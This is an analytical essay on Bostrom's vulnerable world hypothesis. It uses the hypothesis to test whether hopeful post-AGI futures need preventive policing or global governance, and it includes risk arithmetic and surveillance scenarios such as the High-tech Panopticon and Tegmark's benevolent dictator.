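# Do optimistic post-AGI futures need mass surveillance or world government? The vulnerable world hypothesis as a test

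## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as an able human. Superintelligence is AI that does nearly all of it far better than any human. Depicted futures are essays, scenarios, contest entries and novels that describe a world after AGI. Many are hopeful, and these combine very powerful technology, wide access to it and a lot of personal freedom. They often leave out what stops someone from using the technology to kill a great many people.

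The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH), which bears directly on that omission, is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its first careful analysis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Looser versions are older. Bertrand Russell arguably voiced one in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

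AGI could speed up every kind of invention, including dangerous kinds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that such rapid technological progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but adds that technology can also protect against catastrophe.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than particularly careful technology policy. European ships and weapons ruined whole societies in the Americas and Australia, but those societies had not invented them. He worries that people can take a ball out of the urn but cannot put it back.

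His main thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts from real history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb built on that principle turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. The energy itself is comparatively cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy in a kilotonne of explosive yield would cost around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, whereas the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

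Now suppose that the obstacle had not been there, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard sees at once that this must stay secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein convince President Roosevelt of the danger, as they did in fact, and the government bans nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories. It has to close university departments without giving a reason. Some of the dismissed students and professors guess the reason correctly, and some of those tell their friends to impress them. Spies carry the secret abroad. Even if nothing leaks, physicists in other countries discover it for themselves.

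The authorities could try to restrict the ingredients instead. They couldn't ban metal, because civilisation depends on it. They could stop glass production and confiscate window panes, but broken glass would remain in the landscape for years, and some people would hide their batteries. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see what happens would be destroying cities. The survivors would leave the towns and live without electricity or glass, subject to informers, constant police raids and summary execution for possessing banned household goods.

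Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order break down and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody has the means to assemble a bomb. The knowledge of how to make one survives, so the danger returns as soon as anybody relearns how to make sheet glass and an electric generator.

The story changes one fact of physics and leaves human nature the same. Before anyone had worked out the physics, nobody could have known whether our world was like the one in the story.

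### The claim and its terms

In Bostrom's formal statement, if technological development continues, a set of capabilities will at some point arrive that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The overall probability of devastation could still be low in a vulnerable world, because people might change that condition.

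Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and defines it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, so no dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they had to sacrifice a great deal.

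Bostrom uses "anarchy" to mean both the absence of a world government and the inability of states to fully prevent individuals from committing crimes. Every state forbids murder, for example, but people still commit it. Countries can survive that failure rate when each murderer kills one person or ten, but they couldn't if each could kill everyone in a city.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as harmful as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or as a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of humanity is about 1.2 billion people today, and that share is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he uses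 a lower one because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. A person who distrusts government surveillance might accept a good deal of it to prevent a catastrophe well short of extinction.

Vulnerabilities can also appear and disappear. The vulnerability in "easy nukes" begins with the discovery and ends only if somebody invents an affordable defence or society loses the ability to make the bombs. Bostrom uses "stabilisation" to mean changing the world order enough that an existing vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. Nielsen adds that no invention is dangerous entirely by itself. The harm from a fire depends on building materials, fire brigades and laws, and the harm from a pathogen depends on its hosts' immune systems.

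### When destruction becomes easy

"Easy nukes" is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition. This type matters most for depicted futures that put powerful tools in everybody's hands.

The argument depends on the large number of people in the world. Bostrom says that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, a plan to extort money, delusion or curiosity. The first attack would put the idea in everyone's mind, which makes further attacks more likely. He draws a partial analogy to malicious hackers, who already cut off city services for ransom, for politics or to see whether they can, though he grants that far fewer people would set off a bomb. He thinks it plausible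 that more than one person in a million would try to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment.

If nobody stops the attackers, a crude estimate of the expected death toll is N × r × d, where N is the number of people able to carry out an attack, r is the share of them who would, and d is the number of deaths per attack. If eight billion people could build the weapon and one in a million were willing to use it, there would be 8,000 attackers, and the toll would reach the 15 per cent threshold if each killed 150,000 people. "Easy nukes" counts as a civilisational vulnerability because hundreds of people acting independently would each destroy a city, even though no single bomber could bring down civilisation.

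In this product, greater ease of use can also make up for less damage per use, and vice versa. Bostrom illustrates this with several variants. In "very easy nukes", even an unskilled person can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which is a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might not quite qualify, because most cities would probably survive, even though groups with the resources of al-Qaeda in 2001 or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought such weapons in the 1990s, would become much more dangerous.

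In the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, the work still takes five semi-skilled people a year, but they now make a biological agent that can kill billions if released at a single point. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he judges that they would likely have used them. So a Type-1 vulnerability exists where it is extremely easy to do moderate harm, or moderately easy to do extreme harm.

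Keeping a technology fairly difficult to master is a real defence against weapons that destroy a district or a city. It may do very little against a weapon that spreads by itself, because defenders have to stop every attempt, and this is a problem for hopeful futures.

### When ordinary motives are enough

Bostrom's Type-2 vulnerabilities can arise from ordinary motives, whereas Type-1 vulnerabilities require people with very unusual ones. In Type-2a, powerful actors, usually states, can cause civilisation-devastating harm and have an incentive to do it. His example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, many of them on submarines, and nuclear strategists widely credit this with keeping the Cold War stable. If submarines had been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and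 one explosion able to wreck warheads over a much wider area, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well and the other would have been destroyed. Even if neither government wanted a war, each would have had an incentive to attack for fear that the other, equally afraid, would move first.

Bostrom sees a real version of this in a race to build superintelligence. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. The harm is the risk imposed on everybody else, and the incentive to take that risk makes the case Type-2a.

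In a type-2b vulnerability, a great many people, none of them powerful, each have reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a world in which the climate is so sensitive that emissions like ours heat it by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Each driver in that world has little reason to stop, because one driver's emissions make almost no difference.

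Bostrom's remaining category, Type-0, covers accidents in which people use a technology with a hidden risk and unintentionally devastate civilisation. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter, and eventually the planet, into strange matter. Analysts put the chance of this at practically zero. Bostrom replies that analyses can be wrong, and cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of six megatons but got fifteen, because they had assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

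### Four routes to stabilisation

Each condition in the hypothesis suggests a way out. People could restrict technological development, change the distribution of motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom thinks only the last two could provide general protection.

Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom calls that unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support a selective approach, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage work on enriching uranium by laser and promote better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Even a month's delay can help if a defence is on its way. But this does not solve the problem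 when the defence is far harder to build than the weapon, or when attack keeps its advantage however advanced technology becomes.

Changing motives can do more against some types of vulnerability than others. Making a few governments more peaceable could greatly reduce the danger of "safe first strike", which would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Screening staff could help in the first years after a biological black ball is discovered, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Bostrom expects changing motives to do very little against a mature Type-1 technology, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

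That figure depends on an assumption about how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number is uncertain because nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. The chance that a residual of R people is large enough then grows with the logarithm of R. Halving R always lowers its base-10 logarithm by about 0.3. For a residual of 1,000, the logarithm falls from 3 to 2.7, which cuts the risk by a tenth. For a residual of a million, it falls from 6 to 5.7, which cuts the risk by a twentieth.

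The estimate depends on the assumption that one person might be enough to carry out an attack. The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts this in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, and suggests that even Type-1 attacks probably need some minimum number of people working together. If that minimum were 100, halving a residual of 1,000 would remove about 30 per cent of the risk, a worthwhile reduction. Ćirković also thinks that Bostrom neglects where the residual comes from. He suspects that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise a significant share of it, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for the size of any such effect, but it is fair to object that the residual is not fixed and that a remedy might enlarge it.

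Ćirković also wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the working knowledge of a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part in detail. But mechanics learn on cars that have already broken down, so the comparison makes the project look easier than it is. Bostrom also notes that risk assessment in general can produce information that makes a danger worse, and a good map of the black balls would help anybody looking for one.

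Preventive policing is the capacity to detect and stop almost every attempt at mass destruction before it succeeds, including attempts by people whom no threat can deter. Bostrom illustrates its extreme form with the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously. Strong global governance is a reliable means of making states cooperate where vital security interests are at stake. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter restatement for general readers by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe, equates it with a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making entity at the top. A singleton could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon, or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and the article takes no position on which is best.

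Global governance and preventive policing address different problems. Domestic surveillance can't stop a government that has decided to strike first, and Bostrom thinks it could make such conflicts worse, so "safe first strike" calls for global governance. "Easy nukes" calls for policing, but a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release calls for both, since one country that declined to police its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom concludes that the two remedies together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. They would not guarantee protection against Type-0 vulnerabilities, where by definition even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead.

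### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen observes that no ordinary experiment could test a claim about all future technologies, though knowledge of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can make it more or less plausible. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they are today. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, and thinks that many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly one without arguing for it.

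Bostrom also does not conclude that the world should build either remedy. The hypothesis provides one reason to do so, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He lists reasons against them, including that they could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad ideology could permanently capture a world government, but he does not say which side outweighs the other. In an interview with Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, reissued as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he complains that people accuse him of advocating the recording device, which he deliberately gave an Orwellian name. He says his gut feeling is with the individual against the state apparatus, but he is closer to agnostic about what would make the future go best.

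Bostrom's argument supports the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the power to settle disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation. It does not support more surveillance or world government in general, such as policing opinion or setting global rules on ordinary matters. The hypothesis also does not require whoever settles disputes between states to be legitimate, so one dominant superpower able to impose order in an emergency would be enough.

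He is firmer about timing. Waiting until a black ball is in plain view would make sense if institutions could be built quickly, but decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, and a reliable surveillance system would take many years to set up. If somebody read a new biology paper and posted a way to misuse it, governments might have only days or hours to respond.

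In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom puts AI and biotechnology "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilisation. He told Greenberg, in the interview that The Cognitive Revolution reissued, that if there is a black ball, it will probably come from something that intermediate levels of AI make possible before superintelligence arrives, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. He added that if AI goes well, it could protect against a range of other dangers.

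## Testing a depicted future against the hypothesis

Bostrom writes about technology and policy and offers no test for stories or scenarios. The test below is reconstructed from his definitions, and he might not accept every step.

### Five features that do not fit together

Many hopeful depicted futures share five features:

1. Technology keeps advancing.
2. A great many people have access to its most powerful forms.
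3. People's motives stay as varied as they are now, so a few people would like to cause mass destruction.
4. Policing and global governance stay about as weak as they are now.
5. Nothing devastates civilisation.

The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts that if technology keeps advancing while motives vary and policing and governance stay weak, devastation will at some point become extremely likely. If the hypothesis is true, a future with these conditions and wide access to technology is unlikely to avoid devastation, at least over a long period. Wide access is not one of the hypothesis's own conditions, but it matters here because it creates the Type-1 danger, in which the apocalyptic residual gets hold of the weapon. Restricting access would not remove a Type-2a danger, since a few governments are enough to cause it.

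A writer who wants the happy ending must therefore drop one of the first four features, reject the hypothesis, rely on luck, or include a defence that removes the vulnerability.

Some proposals give up some or all technological progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to stop one especially dangerous line of research, as an end goal that countries could reach in stages. Countries would have to verify each other's compliance, so this future also needs somewhat stronger global governance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a short scenario that keeps both advancing technology and wide access. An American company builds a superhuman AI in the 2030s and has it monitor the world, blocking dangerous AI systems but otherwise leaving people free to use advanced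 ones. The paper concludes that some international regime of this kind "seems inevitable" if humanity develops powerful AI and avoids catastrophe. This claim is stronger than any Bostrom makes, because it leaves no room for humanity to avoid catastrophe without such a regime, whether through luck or because the world turns out not to be vulnerable.

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* fixed several of the features in advance. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked for plausible and hopeful accounts of 2045, and 144 teams took part. Entrants had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years, technology was advancing rapidly, the United States, the European Union and China were in an uneasy balance of power, and there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. These rules exclude a single dominant power but allow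 strong treaties, strict policing and limits on access, so an entrant could satisfy them without contradicting the hypothesis. An entrant might also argue that 2045 is too early for the black ball to have appeared.

A depicted future may also rely on luck, provided that the writer admits it. In *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the contest, one entrant calls it "extremely contrived" that AGI develops as fast as it does in their story and that people handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a per cent chance of survival. The danger here is AGI itself rather than someone's misuse of it, but the story still depicts an outcome that its writer thinks very improbable.

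Defence is a more complicated way out because it depends on timing. If a cheap and reliable defence is in place before the weapon arrives, the weapon never makes devastation likely, and the writer has in effect denied that it is a black ball. If the defence arrives later, people have to get through the gap by luck or by some temporary control. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) uses fire as its model of a successful defence. Societies make the surroundings safer rather than trying to make matches that can't burn a house down, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen adds that institutions build such protection slowly, whereas superintelligence could find new threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do. A hopeful writer who relies on defence should therefore explain what speeds up building defences as well as inventing them.

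### The argument for policing and governance

The argument that a good future needs Bostrom's remedies has six premises. The table lists them for the Type-1 danger and gives, for each premise, the futures in which it is false.

| Premise | Futures that deny it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous technology will keep advancing. | People halt it, or slow it for good. |
| At some point it will enable a great many people to cause mass destruction. | No such technology exists, or only a few people ever have access to it. |
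| Some of those people will try. | Nobody wants to any more. |
| No defence will make their attempts harmless in time. | Defence stays ahead of attack. |
| Only preventive policing can stop nearly all the attempts, and only strong global governance can ensure that every country does it. | Narrower controls, for example on materials or laboratories, are enough. |
| A future with a high risk of devastation is not a good one. | People accept the risk and hope for luck. |

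If all six premises are true, a good future needs preventive policing, and also strong global governance wherever one lax country could endanger the rest. A depicted future that includes those remedies is compatible with every premise. If it rules out both, at least one premise must be false in that future, and it is worth identifying which. Some depictions don't address the choice at all, so they have too little detail for readers to tell whether they are compatible with the premises.

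The table omits the Type-2a danger, which policing private citizens would not prevent. A future can therefore be well protected against terrorism and still have no way to prevent war.

Doubts about the premises compound. Someone who gives each of the first five an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only a 33 per cent chance. That is far from proof that the future must contain a surveillance state, but it is far too high to ignore when the alternative is over a billion deaths.

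People could accept the conclusion about what a good future needs and still refuse to build the remedy. Recommending the remedy requires a further premise, that it would do less harm than the threat. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, first questions the premises and then separately weighs the drawbacks and benefits of surveillance. She concludes that real-time surveillance of the whole world is not currently a good idea.

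### How much of the remedy a future needs

Bostrom suggests that a state could build the means of intrusive surveillance in advance and use them only slightly at first. Having those means would be enough to take the world out of one part of the semi-anarchic default condition. A depicted future could therefore include the capacity for strong preventive policing and still show people who are hardly ever watched.

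That arrangement depends on warning. If biologists announce a dangerous discovery and turning it into a weapon takes a month, the authorities can switch the system on in that time. If the first sign of the weapon is its use, the system will have recorded nothing and can't stop the attack. Strong global governance can be left on standby more safely, because preparations for war between large states are usually easier to see than someone making a weapon in a kitchen. Bostrom also concedes that having a surveillance system on standby makes oppression more likely, since somebody may decide to turn it on for other reasons.

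*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how much intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, is the minimum needed to keep the world stable. It suggests that if a national AI project in the United States succeeded, people could leave this question to superintelligent systems. That may be possible, but a depicted future that does this still has to show whether the superintelligence has people watched or protects them some other way.

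A future may also need protection only from particular threats. Bostrom lists measures that would reduce the danger from biology, such as checking the staff of certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine. These measures would not help against a bomb made of glass and metal. He accepts that they are a sensible place to start, but says that they cover only some of the possible black balls and may stop working. He thinks only the two broad remedies would also protect against inventions that nobody has yet imagined.

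The length of the story therefore matters, because one well-chosen measure can explain how people survive twenty years with one known danger, but a story about ten thousand years of rapid invention needs something that works against dangers no one foresaw.

### Ten disasters a year

A simple calculation shows how demanding the policing would be. Suppose that 100 million people are capable of an attack, that one in a million of them tries each year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The numbers are only an illustration, and how many people cheap superintelligence would really make capable is a separate question. If N is the number of capable people, r the share who try in a year and s the share of attempts that succeed, the expected number of disasters is

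N × r × s = 100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 10 a year.

Over a century that comes to 1,000 attacks that would succeed if the police did not stop them. To hold the risk of even one disaster to about 1 per cent a century, the police would have to cut the expected number to 0.01, which means stopping 99.999 per cent of these attacks. A force that stopped 99 per cent would still let through one disaster every ten years on average.

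No single check has to be that good. If attackers had to get past five independent checks that each stopped nine in ten, only one in 100,000 would get past them all. But the checks must be independent. If all five rely on the same software to recognise a dangerous order, one way of fooling it defeats them all. And a system set to miss almost nothing will also flag innocent people.

Sotos (2017) did similar arithmetic in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, multiplying the number of people able to end a civilisation, E, by the chance that each does so in a given year, P. The chance that the civilisation survives for y years is then (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, and its median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. With 10,000 such people and a yearly chance of one in ten million for each, the total risk reaches 1 per cent after about ten years. With a million,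 each person's yearly chance would have to be below one in a billion to hold the ten-year risk to 1 per cent. Sotos, a physician, thinks human nature may make so low a chance impossible.

Policing is only one way to reduce the number of disasters. Limits on access lower N, and changed motives lower r. Defence lowers s, and may also make the attacks that succeed less harmful. Policing leaves all three unchanged and multiplies the number of disasters by the share of otherwise successful attacks that the police miss. The table compares four combinations.

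| Protection | Capable people | Share who try each year | Attempts that would succeed | Would-be successes that police miss | Expected disasters per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | All | 1,000 |
| Policing only | 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Access limits and policing | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
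| Access limits, changed motives and defence | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | All | 0.01 |

The last row shows that several strong but imperfect measures can achieve as much as nearly perfect policing, because the factors multiply. This casts doubt on the premise that only preventive policing can stop nearly all the attempts. The assumptions are still very demanding, however, since 999 out of every 1,000 capable people would have to lose the capability and somebody would have to enforce this.

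The factors can also affect one another. Access limits might remove mostly harmless people and leave the determined ones, who would study for years or take a job in the right laboratory. Sotos points out that a person who acquires the skill specifically to end civilisation has a P of 1, and that one such person is enough. Wider access, in turn, may add many people who would never do any harm. A survey in the *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives a rough idea of how experts expect risk to grow with access. When cybersecurity experts and forecasters assumed that a capability to develop elite software exploits was widely available, their median estimate of yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, which is still far from devastation.

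Sotos counts people as able only if their attack would get through the defences, so in his model a better defence lowers E. But he warns that besides inventing a cure, somebody has to detect the attack, make perhaps billions of doses and deliver them before the disease takes hold. New attacks may also need new defences. If nature allowed a million different attacks and each took only a year to counter, civilisation could remain exposed for a million years.

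A modest improvement can therefore look useless in one world and valuable in another. If a civilisation can expect ten disasters a year, halving the number of people who try to cause one reduces that to five. The chance of a year without any rises from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 150, so the civilisation is still almost certain to suffer one soon. If other measures have already cut the expected number to 0.01 a century, the same halving lowers the chance of a disaster that century from about 1% to about 0.5%.

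Two assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that attackers act independently, but a successful attack might inspire imitators or frighten governments into better precautions. The second is that a single successful attack is intolerable. This is right for a pathogen that kills billions, but if each attack killed a million people in one city, ten a year would take 120 years to kill 15 per cent of humanity, though the economy might collapse much sooner. Police who stopped 99 per cent of those attacks would hold the average toll to 100,000 deaths a year, which would be horrible but well short of civilisational devastation.

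### A medicine printer in every home

Suppose a short story is set in 2060. Every home has a machine that prints medicines and an AI as good as the best biologists, which its owner can modify freely. People have cured most diseases. There are still about 200 independent countries, whose small police forces need a warrant to look at anybody's data. Nobody has carried out a mass attack for twenty years.

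The story has advancing technology, wide access, weak policing and governance, and no devastation. The writer doesn't mention motives, so readers will assume they are ordinary. All five features are present, so the writer should explain why nobody has started a plague with a printed pathogen.

The writer might add that the printer makes only what a central service approves. This is an access limit, but it leaves open who stops people from altering their printers or building new ones. If the service also records every request, the story includes some surveillance, though of printers rather than of people's whole lives. The writer might instead say that every building cleans its air and a new vaccine reaches everyone within a day. That would be a good defence against disease but not against other weapons. The writer could also say that biologists were wrong about engineered plagues, and that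 none can spread widely enough to devastate civilisation. This would mean that biology contains no black ball, and a reader can ask whether that is plausible.

Alternatively, the people in the story may have been lucky. Suppose that only a million printer owners have the skill to make a plague, and that the other numbers are as before. Disasters would then happen once every ten years on average, and the chance of twenty years without one would be about one in seven, so luck is a believable explanation. If the writer extends the peace to a hundred years, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, and luck is no longer a good explanation.

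### What a failed test means

A depicted future that fails the test lacks an explanation. It may still be possible, and even likely if the hypothesis is false. Nielsen observed in his earlier notes that no ordinary experiment can settle the hypothesis, so a person who thinks the world is friendly can read the story of the medicine printers without discomfort. The test only requires that person to state that assumption.

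Vulnerability also comes in degrees, which change with technology and institutions. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen notes that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks smaller groups could now plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. In a story set in a mildly vulnerable world, fairly mild protection could be enough.

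Not every omission is a mistake. A novelist writing about a marriage in 2060 does not have to describe how laboratories are inspected. The omission matters more in an essay that recommends a future, because readers may want to know what they would have to accept to live in it.

Passing the test is easy and doesn't show that a depicted future is plausible or desirable. A story can pass by mentioning a "planetary shield", even if the writer has no idea how it would work. A permanent dictatorship with perfect surveillance also passes, because it explains why nobody has printed a deadly pathogen.

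## Futures that accept preventive policing

In these futures, police, or machines doing police work, can detect attacks in advance and stop them, which explains why nobody has released a deadly pathogen. The writer then has to make such a world attractive to readers who value privacy.

### The case for watching everyone

Ordinary policing relies heavily on deterrence, but the threat of arrest does not deter someone who is ready to die in the attack. Someone has to detect the preparations and interrupt them. Watching known suspects is not enough, because the next attacker may never have broken a law or told anyone about the plan.

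Writers who want everyone to have powerful tools also have a reason to prefer surveillance to limits on access. A government that can't see what people do with a medicine printer has to decide who may own one. If it could monitor how people used the printers, it could let everyone have one and step in only when someone began to print a deadly pathogen, though people would lose privacy.

Bostrom expects other benefits too. Many kinds of crime could nearly vanish, courts could be less harsh, and people with less to fear from strangers might deal with them more freely. But people who know that everything is recorded may stop saying anything unusual, and the system would be as useful to a tyrant as to an honest government. The argument for accepting these serious drawbacks is that if the hypothesis is true and no gentler remedy works, the alternative is the death of more than a billion people.

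### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon shares its name with Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. In Bostrom's scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

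If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit. A wearer who carries on after repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles.

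The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Both software and human overseers check the officers for abuse. In a variant, the system sends an anonymous version of each suspicious clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation. The system doesn't need to break encryption, because the cameras can capture whatever people type and read.

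How well such a system would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how much of the preparation is visible, and whether it looks different from permitted work. Five people who spend a year making a pathogen would give the officers months of video. In the "easy nukes" scenario, someone who slides a piece of metal between two sheets of glass might give them a few minutes, and the nearest response unit could be half an hour away.

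Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. He doesn't say which measure of GDP he used, and the choice made a difference in 2019. One measure converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, and the other, purchasing power parity, adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. The table uses output figures from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) and rounded world populations of 7.7 billion for 2019 and 8.3 billion for 2026.

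| Year | Cost at $140 a person | Share of world GDP at market rates | Share at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

When the paper came out, the claim was true only at purchasing power parity. On the IMF's projection for 2026, it is also true at market exchange rates. Market rates are probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which countries trade with one another, while purchasing power parity is probably better for officers' wages. Poor countries would have to spend a larger share of their output than the world average, and one that produces $1,000 per person a year would spend 14 per cent on the system.

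The $140 is an assumed future price, and it comes to less than 40 cents a day for the tag, the data, the computing and the staff. Human watchers alone could never do the job for that little, since assigning an officer to each of 8 billion people around the clock would take 24 billion eight-hour shifts a day. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) similarly argues that nobody wants to pay police officers to stand on city streets where almost nothing happens, but that machines might end up doing the equivalent.

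Some of the technology for preventive policing already exists. People can now question an AI about video footage in ordinary language, according to *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, or over two for every five people, and increasingly combines them with AI and facial recognition. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), on the same blog, describes the case of Lao Duan, who was blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the system recognised him at a major intersection and displayed his face, name and citizen number on a large electronic billboard, with a message that he was untrustworthy. The vulnerable world hypothesis does not support this use of cameras, since owing money is not an act that almost everyone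 condemns.

### Tegmark's benevolent dictator

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve possible outcomes of the race to build AGI, to help readers decide which they would prefer. In the one he calls "benevolent dictator", a single superintelligence runs the world and tries to help humans flourish. Everyone has a security bracelet or an equivalent implant, which the AI can use to watch, punish, sedate or execute them. The AI forbids people everywhere on Earth to harm one another, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence.

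The bracelet first appears a chapter earlier, where a totalitarian state uses it to upload the wearer's position, health and conversations. It injects a lethal poison if the wearer tries to remove it, and punishes lesser offences with electric shocks or chemicals that cause pain or paralysis. Tegmark comments that such a state would be virtually impossible to overthrow. The benevolent dictator uses the same device, so the hopeful scenario differs from the nightmare in the aims of whoever controls it. The hopeful scenario assumes that the AI's makers worked out how to make it want a flourishing human society before they handed over control, after which nobody could correct a mistake.

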